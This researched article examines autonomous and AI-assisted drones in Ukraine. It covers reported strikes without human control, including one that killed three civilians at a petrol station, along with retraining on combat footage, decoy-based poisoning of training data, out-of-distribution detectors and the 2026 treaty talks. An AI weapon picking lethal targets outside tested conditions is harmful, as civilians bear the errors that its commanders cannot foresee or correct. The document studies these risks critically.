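Drones in Ukraine have reportedly chosen human targets on their own. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* summarises a New Scientist interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said that in 2024 Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in a "Terminator mode", with instructions to attack whatever they found.

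Two Russian soldiers died in a test of fully autonomous drones, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). A later article in the same journal, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), places the test near Chasiv Yar and still treats it as unconfirmed, rightly, because the claim depends on one man's account, given two years after the event. His role is also unclear. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* describes the aircraft as his, while *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that his current company wasn't involved.

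If the account is accurate, these drones were autonomous weapons by any definition, but the test produced almost no information about their reliability. The drones sent back no video, and operators later found the bodies using piloted drones. Nobody has said what happened to the other drones or whether anything besides soldiers was in the area.

A model ordered to attack everything in an area doesn't have to tell a soldier from a farmer, so it can kill a farmer without making an error. Whether the attack is lawful then depends almost entirely on the person who chose the area and what that person knew about who was in it.

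### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The petrol station attack of 6 July 2026 is better documented. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) sets out the evidence from a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. The drone, a cheap Russian model called the Molniya, flew in a group of about six. Ukrainian investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the drones but no antennas for an operator's signals, and none of the group was transmitting. The computer in the drone was unencrypted. It contained pictures of the terrain along the route and code that, the investigators said, listed the kinds of target it had been trained to attack.

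The missing antennas alone prove little, since a drone without one could be flying a fixed route to a fixed point, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes. The code is much stronger evidence, but only Ukrainian experts and officials have described it, and Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. These experts and officials showed the reporters two similar drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographed computer was its product. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Bondar said the case would be the first documented one of its kind if the findings are confirmed, and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) likewise reports only what experts believe. It is reasonable to think the drone probably selected its final target, but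 this has not yet been established.

The drone dived towards the petrol station but hit the wall of a building beside it, killing three people. Investigators think it was aiming at the propane tanks. If so, the deaths resulted from a miss. A miss is usually harmless to bystanders, but only where the ground around the target is empty.

The reason it missed is unknown. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, thinks its makers trained it in virtual reality to track particular objects. A model trained on simulated tanks may well do worse on real ones, as happened in the radar experiments. But a gust of wind or a loose control surface would explain the crash equally well.

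Better target recognition might not have saved anyone. Local officials said the drones' targets included petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks. If a civilian station's tanks are not a valid target, the people who built the training set had already made the decisive error, and even a drone that always hit its tank would commit a false engagement each time.

Ukraine says that Russia has tested such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Former Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets on their own. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from the Ukrainian tests, but Crimea is under Russian control, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

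### No published rate of false engagements

None of these sources gives a rate of false engagements for any weapon used in Ukraine. The Decoder, citing CSIS, gives the closest figure, a 1.6% false alarm rate for the Zvook microphone network. Zvook doesn't attack anything, and it is unclear whether 1.6% is the share of its alarms that are false or the share of harmless sounds that set it off.

Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian software could tell a tank from a person, but that telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, was an unsolved problem. A CSIS study credits AI with countering decoys but also lists them among the most pressing problems for target recognition.

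Strikes with terminal guidance reveal little about whether a model can choose targets reliably, because the pilot chooses the target and a strike on the wrong truck still counts as a hit. Drones that choose their own targets should be producing that data quickly. According to the Institute for the Study of War, by May 2025 Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones a day, or 900 to 1,500 a month, of a type that selects and attacks targets without an operator's approval. To judge their reliability, an outsider would need to know what each drone hit, what else was in view and who checked, but neither army has published any of this.

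Success rates of 70–80% do not show what happened in the other 20–30% of attacks. If all 10,000 of the AI drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 flew at that rate, 2,000 to 3,000 of them would have missed their targets. Most of those probably lost their way or fell in empty fields, but nobody has said how many hit a house, a civilian car or a friendly position.

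## Retraining on battlefield data

Engineers can use footage from attacks in Ukraine to train the next version of a model. Improving a weapon through repeated combat use is called battle-hardening. Units record what the weapon's camera films, and analysts label the recordings by marking each vehicle and naming its type. Engineers retrain the model on the labelled footage, check the new version on footage they held back from training, and send it to the units, whose flights supply the next recordings.

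Retraining on new battlefield footage is attractive mainly because the footage shows current snow, netting and vehicles, so the training data can keep up with changing conditions. But retraining can also make a model worse, for instance if the labels are wrong.

In 2022, a team built a system called OCHI so that Ukrainian commanders could watch video from all nearby drone crews on one screen. The team only later realised that the video was worth keeping. By late 2024, the fighting was adding five or six terabytes a day to the recordings, according to ThePrint.

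### From roadside cameras to drone footage

The Avengers team had to change its models completely within months. When Russia invaded in February 2022, its equipment was moving across Ukraine by road. According to CSIS, the volunteers who later became the team collected footage from fixed cameras along major roads, labelled it and trained models to recognise the vehicles. The footage's metadata showed where each vehicle was.

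When Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine, the roadside cameras had little left to film. The team began receiving drone footage instead, in which vehicles appeared from many angles, at many sizes and in varying resolution. The old models still worked as well as before on roadside images, but few people needed that any more, so more training on footage from the same cameras would not have helped.

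The team responded by building a shared dataset that could outlast any one model. The ministry had too few people to label it, so volunteers and private companies did much of the labelling. The team wrote common labelling rules on matters such as resolution, season and metadata. Without them, one group might label a burned-out tank as a tank while another left it unmarked, and the model would learn from contradictory labels. Engineers can also filter the dataset, so a drone maker, for example, can request footage that matches its own product's altitude, camera and resolution. The training images are then closer to those the model will process in use.

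The models are checked on a validation set that shares no content with the training data. If a model has learned to detect a particular Russian tank, the set includes that tank in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind an anti-drone net. This is a much harder test than a random sample of the training footage. CSIS says the set also makes it possible to assess false positives accurately, but that would require many examples of harvesters, wrecks and empty bushes, which CSIS doesn't mention.

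The dataset now has 5 million labelled frames, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. They come from "tens of thousands of combat flights", according to the defence minister in The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*. 50,000 flights would mean an average of 100 frames per flight, many of them nearly identical. Engineers therefore need to hold back whole flights for testing rather than random frames. Holding back the most recent flights is better still, because the model is then tested on footage newer than its training data, as it would be in use.

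The ministry also says that a system trained on this data detects 70% of all enemy targets in more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. It doesn't explain how it counted the targets, and targets that everyone missed are hard to count. If analysts logged 1,000 targets and the software found 700 of them, the measured rate would be 70%, but if the analysts and the software had both missed another 250, the true rate would be 56%. The ministry gives no figure for false alarms.

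### Learning the sound of a new drone

Retraining can work well when the task suits it, as it does for Zvook, a Ukrainian microphone network. Its stations listen for low-flying drones and missiles, which radar often misses. CSIS reports that the team takes about a week to record a new type of drone and then updates the stations remotely, so all of them can recognise a drone that only some have picked up.

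Zvook has advantages over an attack drone. Its stations usually survive an encounter with a target and keep recording. They also have fixed positions and known microphones, so less changes between training and use. Ukrainian forces often switch on radar in response to an acoustic alert, so the team may be able to check a station's detections against radar data. A false alarm may waste a crew's time, but it doesn't by itself cause an attack.

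A week is also short compared with the pace of drone design in Ukraine, where designs evolve every six weeks according to cUAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three year drone technology pact*. But the week covers only data collection, and during that time the network may miss the new drone or confuse it with a known one.

### Opening the data to companies and allies

In March 2026, the Ukrainian government adopted a resolution that lets outside companies train models on combat data through a platform called Avengers Labs. The ministry argues that private companies could hardly build a comparable dataset themselves. Applicants must have no Russian owners or managers and no business in Russia, among other conditions.

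About 30 Ukrainian companies were using the platform by November, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which relays a New York Times report. The companies pay nothing but must license the resulting software to the Ukrainian army. The head of one company said that his model's rate of false signals was below 5% during training. This is weak evidence of reliability, because a model can do well on footage it has learned from and badly on other footage.

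Britain became the first foreign government with access to Ukraine's AI training platform, under an agreement signed in August. Its defence ministry has invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). The companies work inside a secure system and can't download the footage. Ukraine removes identifying details and releases the data after a delay, to protect soldiers who are still fighting. Denmark followed with a letter of intent in November (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*).

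A second Ukrainian platform, Brave1 Dataroom, focuses on aerial drones, especially the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. More than 100 companies have access, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. They can train interceptors on ordinary and thermal images taken in different weather, at different times of day and with different sensors. This variety is more useful than volume if it covers the conditions in which the interceptors will fly.

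Companies also sell battlefield data. The American company Enabled Intelligence sells labelled data from half a million hours of drone footage, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (2026). Kyiv Post reports that the company didn't disclose where the footage came from. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge which fronts, seasons and cameras the data represents.

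### Measuring whether the fixes work

Engineers have long used reliability-growth models to check whether finding and fixing faults makes a machine more dependable. One of the best known is Crow-AMSAA, named after the statistician Larry Crow and the US Army organisation where he developed it. It gives the expected total number of failures after t hours, miles or flights:

N(t) = λt^β

The number λ sets the scale, and β describes the trend. Failures occur at a constant rate if β is 1, become rarer if it is below 1, and become more frequent if it is above 1.

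With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the expected number of failures is the square root of the number of flights. That gives ten failures in the first 100 flights and 20 in the first 400, so the second ten are spread over 300 flights. The failure rate after t flights is λβt^(β−1), which is 5% at flight 100 and 2.5% at flight 400. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the expected totals form a straight line with slope β, so engineers can see whether the fixes are reducing failures as fast as expected. If they count only missed attacks as failures, the curve leaves out false engagements.

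The forecast assumes that λ and β stay the same, so future flights must resemble past ones apart from the effect of further fixes. This is reasonable for an engine on a test stand, but it fails when the enemy adopts a new covering or the unit moves to another theatre. In this example, the curve predicts about 2.4 failures in the 100 flights after flight 400, but there will be about 20 if the new covering defeats the model on one flight in five. The engineers then have to start a new curve for recognition, although the earlier flights may still be good evidence about the battery and the motors.

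Easier conditions can make retraining look more effective than it is. A unit that moves from woodland to open fields will probably record fewer failures even if nobody has improved the model. Engineers can separate the effect of retraining from that of the conditions by running old and new versions on the same footage. Suppose version 1 recognised 70% of vehicles in January and version 5 recognises 90% in May. If version 1 also recognises 88% of the vehicles in the May footage, retraining accounts for only two of the 20 percentage points gained.

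### What a slow update costs

The value of retraining depends heavily on how long it takes. Suppose a model hits 75% of targets when it is current and 40% when it is stale, and the enemy changes its methods every eight weeks. If retraining takes two weeks, the model is stale for two weeks and current for six:

(2 × 40% + 6 × 75%) / 8 ≈ 66%

If retraining takes six weeks, the average is (6 × 40% + 2 × 75%) / 8, or about 49%. If it takes eight weeks or more, each update arrives too late and the average stays at 40%. A better model doesn't easily make up for the delay. One that reached 90% when current would still average only about 53% if retraining took six weeks.

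The delay starts when the enemy changes, before engineers begin work. It includes the time needed to notice the problem, collect and label footage, train the model, check it and install it on drones at the front. For a British company using Avengers Labs, it also includes Ukraine's delay in releasing the data. If Ukraine released the data after four weeks, a company that could retrain in two would be six weeks behind.

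Skipping some of the checks saves time. Suppose a proper check adds a week, which lowers the average hit rate from 66% to about 62%. Suppose also that without the check, one update in ten is faulty and leaves the model hitting only 20% of targets for the remaining six weeks. The average hit rate is then also about 62%, but a faulty update may also make the model attack the wrong things, which is a good reason to keep the check.

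The example assumes that the enemy changes on a fixed schedule. If the enemy instead changed six weeks after each successful update, a team that retrained in two weeks would still average 66%, but a team that retrained in six would average 57.5%, because its model would be current half the time. The faster team's advantage would be about 9 points instead of 17.

### Missing footage and wrong labels

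Engineers often get the poorest records from the flights they most need to study. An attack drone destroys its camera when it hits something and usually crashes out of reach when it misses, and jamming often cuts off its video before either happens. Reconnaissance drones return and can film for much longer, so they probably supply a large share of the footage. But they tend to film vehicles from further away than an attack drone does in its last few hundred metres, when the vehicle grows from a small patch to fill the picture.

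Well-hidden targets cause a related problem. If neither the software nor an analyst detects a tank under a net, the frame may enter the dataset as a picture of empty ground. Retraining on that frame teaches the model to ignore the kind of target it should learn to find.

Labels are uncertain even when the footage survives. An analyst looking at a few blurred pixels may have to guess whether a vehicle is a tank, a wreck or an inflatable decoy. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out over a large dataset, unlike consistent ones. If analysts mistake a certain type of decoy for a real tank in both the training and the validation footage, a model that repeats their mistake will get a perfect score on those decoys.

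The Avengers team also developed models to help analysts with labelling, which saves a lot of work but can pass the models' errors into the training data. Suppose the software labels ten harvesters as tanks and a tired analyst corrects six. The next model is then trained on the other four as examples of tanks. Engineers can limit this by having a second person label a sample without seeing the software's suggestions.

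### When a fix breaks something else

Teaching a model a new skill can weaken its old ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a thermal detector labels a vehicle as a tank if its engine is more than 15°C warmer than the ground. The winter footage includes many parked tanks that are only 8°C warmer, so retraining lowers the threshold to 6°C. The detector now finds those tanks, but in July it also flags civilian cars that the old version ignored, because the sun has heated them to 10°C above the ground.

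The usual remedy is to mix old footage with the new during retraining. Here, the mixed footage would show the engineers that no single temperature limit works in both seasons, and that the model also has to use the vehicle's shape. Engineers can also keep a separate model for each season. The Avengers team's many small models help in a similar way, because retraining the model for one drone leaves the others unchanged.

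An enemy can also influence the training data without breaking into a computer, by controlling what the drones film. If decoys share some visible feature and analysts correctly label them as decoys, the model may learn to ignore anything with that feature, including real tanks. Ukraine's checks on companies and its ban on downloads protect the dataset from spies and thieves, but not from scenes staged for the camera. Engineers can reduce the risk by comparing footage from several places and testing each update on older pictures of confirmed vehicles. They are unlikely to catch every case, because correctly labelled pictures raise little suspicion.

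### Moving to another front

Retraining that improves a model in one place may help little in another. Bondar, of CSIS, said that conditions vary greatly along the front in Ukraine, from static trenches around Bakhmut to areas where Russian troops keep advancing in waves. Ukrainian developers have therefore built datasets for particular sectors and types of drone, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. A model that needs different data for another sector will probably also need it for another war.

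Britain is considering using the Avengers data for "decision support and target identification functions", a defence source told Janes (2026). The data should be most useful against Russian equipment on similar terrain. It would be less useful for recognising other armies' vehicles in a desert, and even less useful for deciding what isn't a target there, because the local lorries, farm machines and buses would be different.

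One early British project, further removed from the front, turns buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that guards military bases against protesters and spies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. The project uses Ukrainian data, but a British base has its own soil, traffic and visitors, so the developers will need recordings from the site to know how often the sensor raises a false alarm.

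### Laboratory tests go stale too

Defenders of retraining on battlefield data can fairly reply that most of these objections also apply to laboratory tests. Those tests are built around a particular landscape, set of vehicles and set of assumptions about the enemy, and their results become outdated without anyone noticing, while combat footage at least shows what the enemy is doing now.

The American drone maker Skydio designed its X2 drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, which reflected wars in Iraq and Afghanistan where the enemy did little jamming. Skydio told CSIS that the X2 used fixed radio frequencies and that in Ukraine it lost contact with its operators and much of its range. The fault was in the radio rather than in target recognition, but it came from designing for a different enemy. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024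 while developing a replacement that can resist jamming.

The reply is a strong argument against treating an old certificate as proof of reliability, but it doesn't show that combat use can replace testing. Testers on a range know what every object is and can count every launch, while in combat they may never learn what a lost drone's sensors were pointed at.

Evidence from controlled tests and evidence from combat work best together. In 2024, the American company Shield AI flew its V-BAT reconnaissance drone on a Ukrainian range with seven jammers running at once. Ukrainian forces then flew it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a Russian air-defence battery. The range test showed that the drone could cope with known jamming, and the mission showed that it could work against a real enemy at least once. Recognition models can be tested in a similar way, by regularly adding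 new combat footage to a controlled test.

### Models that learn in use

Nearly all of this concerns frozen models, which engineers update between missions. A continual-learning model would keep adjusting its own weights after deployment. In principle, this could remove most of the retraining delay, since a weapon that encountered a new kind of camouflage in the morning could adapt by the afternoon, even without a radio link.

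CSIS describes techniques that would let a system learn from each operation, but says the AI recognition systems used in Ukraine were still limited to basic recognition and tracking. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, an opinion article by the researcher Ayeza Areej in Homeland Security News Wire, also acknowledges that the weapons in the reported autonomous attacks in Ukraine did not adapt to battlefield data.

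The main technical difficulty is that training needs correct labels, and a drone in flight has nobody to supply them. It could treat its own most confident answers as correct, but if it gave a harvester a score of 0.95 for "tank", training on that answer would push the wrong score even higher. A one-way attack drone can't learn from the result of its attack, because the attack destroys it. A gun turret or a reusable drone could continue learning, but would still need someone to confirm what it had hit.

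Learning in use also makes test results much harder to apply. If 100 drones carry the same frozen model, a test of that version applies to all of them, and engineers can restore the previous version if it fails. If each drone learns from its own flights, there are soon 100 different models, none of them tested in its current form. Areej argues that certification is therefore no longer reliable, and that an enemy could use deception to exploit the learning. She reports no experimental results, but her reasoning is sound. She also asks who would be responsible if an adapted weapon attacked a civilian vehicle, since its developer, certifier and commander might all have approved a model that behaved differently.

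Frequent updates to frozen models raise a milder form of the same problem, because each new version weakens the earlier test evidence. But engineers can check a frozen version before it controls a weapon. They can also run a learning model alongside the frozen one, recording its outputs without letting it control anything, and adopt its changes only after testing them. This slows adaptation, but the learning model's mistakes are recorded in a log instead of causing an attack.

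## Keeping a weapon within the conditions it was tested for

Even a fast team needs days or weeks to retrain a model, and the old version usually stays in use in the meantime. Commanders can reduce the danger by restricting where, when and against what they use the weapon. Engineers can also add software that detects unfamiliar conditions and stops the weapon from attacking. Restrictions only work against problems that people foresee, so the software would ideally catch the rest.

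### Limits on area, time, targets and civilians

News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The law of war still requires the attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A commander launching an autonomous weapon therefore has to weigh the likely harm to people near every target it might strike, rather than near one target as in an ordinary strike. Operating limits make this easier by ruling out most of those strikes.

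Limits on area and duration reduce the number of civilian objects the weapon encounters. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles, and a search area of 4 square kilometres contains 20 of them, with 30 more driving in every hour. In a 20-minute search, the weapon encounters about 30 civilian vehicles. If the model's mistakes are independent, it has a 26% chance of flagging at least one. In a two-hour search, the weapon encounters about 80, and the chance rises to 55%. Quadrupling the area while keeping the 20-minute limit raises the chance from 26% to about 63%. A short limit also makes the commander's information less likely to be out of date, since a road that was empty at launch may have a bus on it an hour later.

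These two limits are the easiest to enforce because they need only a clock, a navigation system and a written rule. But jamming can also affect navigation. If a drone's position may be wrong by 500 metres, only the central 1 by 1 kilometre of a 2 by 2 kilometre permitted area is safe, a quarter of the total.

A limit on target type is weaker than it sounds because it relies on the weapon's own model to identify targets. If the model labels a harvester as a tank, an order to attack only tanks doesn't protect the harvester. The limit works best when few civilian objects resemble the target, as with warships, or when a second kind of sensor can confirm the label.

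The limit that protects civilians most is to use the weapon only where there are none, but somebody has to establish that there are none. A reconnaissance video doesn't show people in a cellar, or a driver who is about to turn onto the road. Engineers could train a model to detect civilians, but it would have the same weaknesses under distribution shift as the model that detects tanks.

Before launch, the commander has to judge whether all these limits are met, using information from scouts, forecasters and the weapon's developers. After launch, nobody can revise that judgement if the weapon has no radio link. A time limit is especially useful for such a weapon, because someone must then repeat the judgement before the next flight.

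### How software detects unfamiliar conditions

Hodge and colleagues reviewed detection methods as part of a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. They call a system's approved conditions its operational design domain. Claims of safety hold only inside this domain, and in complex surroundings it isn't easy to tell when a system has left it. They recommend that developers decide in advance what the system should do immediately after a warning, how people will assess it and how engineers will fix the cause.

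A model can also fail inside the approved conditions, as with the rare road signs mentioned earlier. A detector that measures how much a picture resembles the training data may catch such cases. But the review also describes failures on things the data did cover, for instance when engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. The detector will often miss these failures because the pictures resemble the training data.

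Out-of-distribution detection scores how unfamiliar each picture is and issues a warning if the score passes a threshold. One method treats a picture as unfamiliar if the classifier's top score is low. This method misses objects like the combine harvester described earlier, which can score high for "tank" even if it matches every label poorly. A second method uses the classifier's highest raw number, which is low for such an object.

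A third method, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a picture's features are from their training average, taking into account how much they normally vary:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the list of features, μ is their average for the nearest type of object in the training data, and Σ describes how the features vary together. With length as the only feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the tanks in the training data average 9 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5, a 14-metre lorry is ten standard deviations away, so the detector would easily flag it, even though the length-based classifier described earlier gave it a probability of almost 1 of being a tank.

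### Missed warnings and needless aborts

Most detectors don't separate familiar and unfamiliar pictures so cleanly. The table compares two invented detectors whose scores follow bell curves of equal width. Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The weak detector has an AUROC of 0.76 and the strong one 0.98.

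| Needless aborts per 100 familiar flights | Missed warnings per 100 unfamiliar flights, weak detector | Missed warnings per 100 unfamiliar flights, strong detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 25 |
| 5 | 74 | 9 |
| 20 | 44 | 2 |
| 50 | 16 | Fewer than 1 |

Engineers can set the rate of needless aborts fairly accurately because they have many familiar pictures, but they can't set the rate of missed warnings without pictures of the conditions they failed to foresee. Warnings are also less useful when problems are rare. If 10 flights in 100 meet unfamiliar conditions and the weak detector stops 20% of familiar flights, it gives about 18 needless warnings and correctly flags 6 of the 10 unfamiliar flights.

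Almansour and Tonguz tested six single-picture methods on aerial photographs, using the network that had lost the most accuracy on a new collection. The methods' AUROC values ranged from 0.71 to 0.77, close to that of the weak detector in the table. At thresholds that caught 95% of the new photographs, the methods would also have flagged 83–88% of the familiar ones. Some researchers define this measure the other way round, in which case the methods accepted 95% of the familiar photographs and missed 83–88% of the new ones. Error rates this high would make the methods useless for a weapon under either definition.

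The network still labelled 84 of every 100 new photographs correctly, so even a perfect detector of new photographs would mostly have flagged ones the network got right. Speed was less of a problem, as the methods took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per picture, though they ran on a data-centre processor far more powerful than a small drone's chip.

Almansour and Tonguz also tested methods that compare a batch of 16, 32 or 64 pictures with the training data. These generally detected the change better, and one did so consistently even with 16 pictures, although performance varied with the network and the new collection. A drone filming at 30 frames a second collects 64 pictures in about two seconds, but consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so it might need a minute or more to collect 64 that differ enough to be useful. That delay may be acceptable during a search, but not during a final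 dive.

### Answering only when the model is likely to be right

A weapon could hold back only when its answer is likely to be wrong, rather than whenever a picture is unfamiliar, since unfamiliar pictures often cause no error. This is called selective prediction. Its two main measures are precision, the share of answers that are right, and coverage, the share of cases the system answers. A weapon with low coverage would pass up many real targets.

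In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how much data it takes to certify such a system. Their data include requests to digital assistants, online comments and pictures of skin lesions, but no military data.

Suppose a model's answers have a true error rate of 5% and engineers want to certify a precision of at least 90%. For an 80% chance of passing the test, they need 179 answered examples. Separate guarantees for each of 50 groups require 450 examples per group, or 22,500 in total. If the true error rate is 9%, they need 13,407 per group, or about 670,000 in total. The same numbers would apply to a weapon that needed separate guarantees for 50 combinations of target and terrain.

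The share of cases a system can still answer also varies greatly. At the same 90% target, a comment-moderation system with 89% raw accuracy could answer 97% of cases, while a system for choosing software tools with 83% accuracy could answer only 17%.

Certificates can also become outdated. When requests that fitted none of an assistant's categories rose to 30% of the total, precision fell to 75.3%. If the researchers knew the new mix exactly, they could raise precision to 93.5%, but coverage fell to 45.5%. When they had to estimate the mix, as a commander on a moving front line would have to, precision reached only 86.7%, with 68.7% coverage.

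### Changes that leave the picture looking familiar

If a ceasefire begins at noon, a tank looks the same at 12:01 as it did at 11:59, but it may no longer be a valid target. No detector that uses only pictures can detect this change. If the pictures have the same distribution before and after the ceasefire begins, so does any score calculated from them, and the detector gives warnings at the same rate.

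Priye and colleagues simulated a similar change by turning some of a model's confident, correct answers into errors without altering the inputs. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating with new labelled examples restored precision to 91.3%, but the system then answered only about half the requests. At 10%, it answered none. A monitor that checked a sample of answers detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. Armed forces would usually find such checks much harder, because they often don't know what their drones hit.

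A time limit handles the ceasefire better than a detector does. If every drone must stop after 20 minutes, the last one launched before noon cannot attack after 12:20. A commander who knows about the ceasefire in advance can stop launching at 11:40.

A detector can also miss a new object if the model represents it much like the objects it was trained on. If the network has learned to ignore the features that distinguish a harvester from a tank, a detector that uses the same internal features cannot tell them apart either. A separately trained network or another sensor might help, provided it doesn't make the same mistake.

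### When holding back does harm

Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, criticise the usual approach, which they call "detect and abstain". Needless warnings can be dangerous. In hospitals, for example, frequent false alarms lead staff to stop responding, which endangers patients. If no person is available to take over, a system that abstains does nothing.

A weapon can also cause harm by holding fire or breaking off an attack. A missile-defence system that holds fire may let a missile reach a ship. A one-way drone that breaks off an attack still carries a warhead, and it will come down when its battery runs out, if not before. Before the final dive, it may be able to circle and look again or ask an operator. One second before impact, at 30 metres a second, it has only 30 metres in which to turn away, and it could hit a house that the original attack did not endanger. Testing therefore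 needs to cover aborts as well as attacks, and designers may need to prevent the drone from starting an abort after a certain point.

Lin and Lee suggest monitoring safety directly. One of their systems predicts a vehicle's path and warns if the vehicle is likely to break a safety rule. In simulations of self-driving cars, it caught most violations in time even when conditions changed, but it still needs to run faster for real-time use. This would suit a rule about staying inside a permitted area. It wouldn't be enough for avoiding civilian vehicles, because the monitor would first have to recognise them.

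Another suggestion is to correct the picture instead of abstaining, for example by removing noise or adjusting the contrast until it looks more like the training data. This partly restored the accuracy of image classifiers in bad weather. It is promising for haze, but it can't reveal a vehicle hidden under a net, and the model may still classify a harvester as a tank even when the picture is clearer.

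### Three positions on rules

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. It is concerned that users who can't predict or limit a weapon's effects will struggle to comply with the rules that protect civilians. Since 2021, it has proposed restrictions on target types, duration, area and situations of use, including allowing use only in places without civilians.

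States need to define "unpredictable" before they can prohibit weapons on that basis. Nobody can be sure how a model will respond to a new image, even if the model no longer changes after training. The most workable test would be whether the user has good evidence of how the weapon behaves in the conditions where it will be used. Under this test, the same drone could count as predictable over open sea but not over a town.

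Opponents of new binding rules commonly argue that existing law is sufficient because the law of war already applies to every weapon. US policy pairs this view with the principle of "appropriate human judgment", which relies on testing, training and sound design instead of human control over each strike. An indiscriminate attack is indeed illegal whatever software carries it out. But existing law doesn't specify how much evidence a state needs before it trusts a model, so two states could apply the same law with very different standards of testing.

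Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, propose rules based on how systems behave. Extra oversight would apply if a system meets two criteria:

- It needs machine learning to function, and this creates risks such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar surroundings.
- The machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about using lethal force, with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a person supervises it.

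This covers a different set of weapons from the US directive. It would probably leave out the Harpy, which matches radar signals against a library, and include a drone with learned terminal guidance even if a pilot chose its target. That makes it better suited to questions of reliability under distribution shift, because a model can fail in snow whether the drone carrying it is autonomous or piloted.

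Simmons-Edler and colleagues want governments to agree on shared tests, including minimum performance when conditions change, and to record failures that appear only after deployment. For example, a weapon might be trained on many landscapes, including the tropics, but validated only in temperate Europe. Repeated adjustments to improve its European results could make it worse in the tropics. They also criticise the US directive for not defining how "substantial" a model update must be to require a new review.

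Under the proposal, a voluntary group of states would maintain the standards and revise them as the technology changed, rather than fixing them in a treaty. Each government would test its own weapons and could keep sensitive details secret. That makes the plan easier for armed forces to accept, but a state could still run weak tests and claim to have met the standard. The group could coordinate audits, though a voluntary body would have little power over a member that refused one.

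### The treaty talks of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They gave a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) until the end of 2026 to agree on elements of a possible new instrument. The draft definition in the group's *Rolling text* (2025) covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair later told a UN meeting.

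States announced their agreement before the text was public, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), so outsiders couldn't examine any wording on testing or on limits of area, duration and civilian presence. The clearest reported change is the removal of "predictably" and "reliably", which the US and Russia secured.

Without stated conditions, the word "reliably" would not have set a standard, but it would have given other states a reason to ask for test results. The convention's amended protocol on mines is already far more precise. It requires that no more than one in 1,000 anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance still work as mines after 120 days. By the zero-failure rule, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 successful tests. A numerical limit is easier to set for mines because a timer works the same way in any field, whereas a recognition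 model's error rate depends on what is in the field.

By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Halfway through the convention's review conference in November, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the conference made decisions by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Russia, the United States and Israel were the main opponents of a binding result, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026).

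On 21 November, the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A News reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. It also pointed to an October resolution of a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

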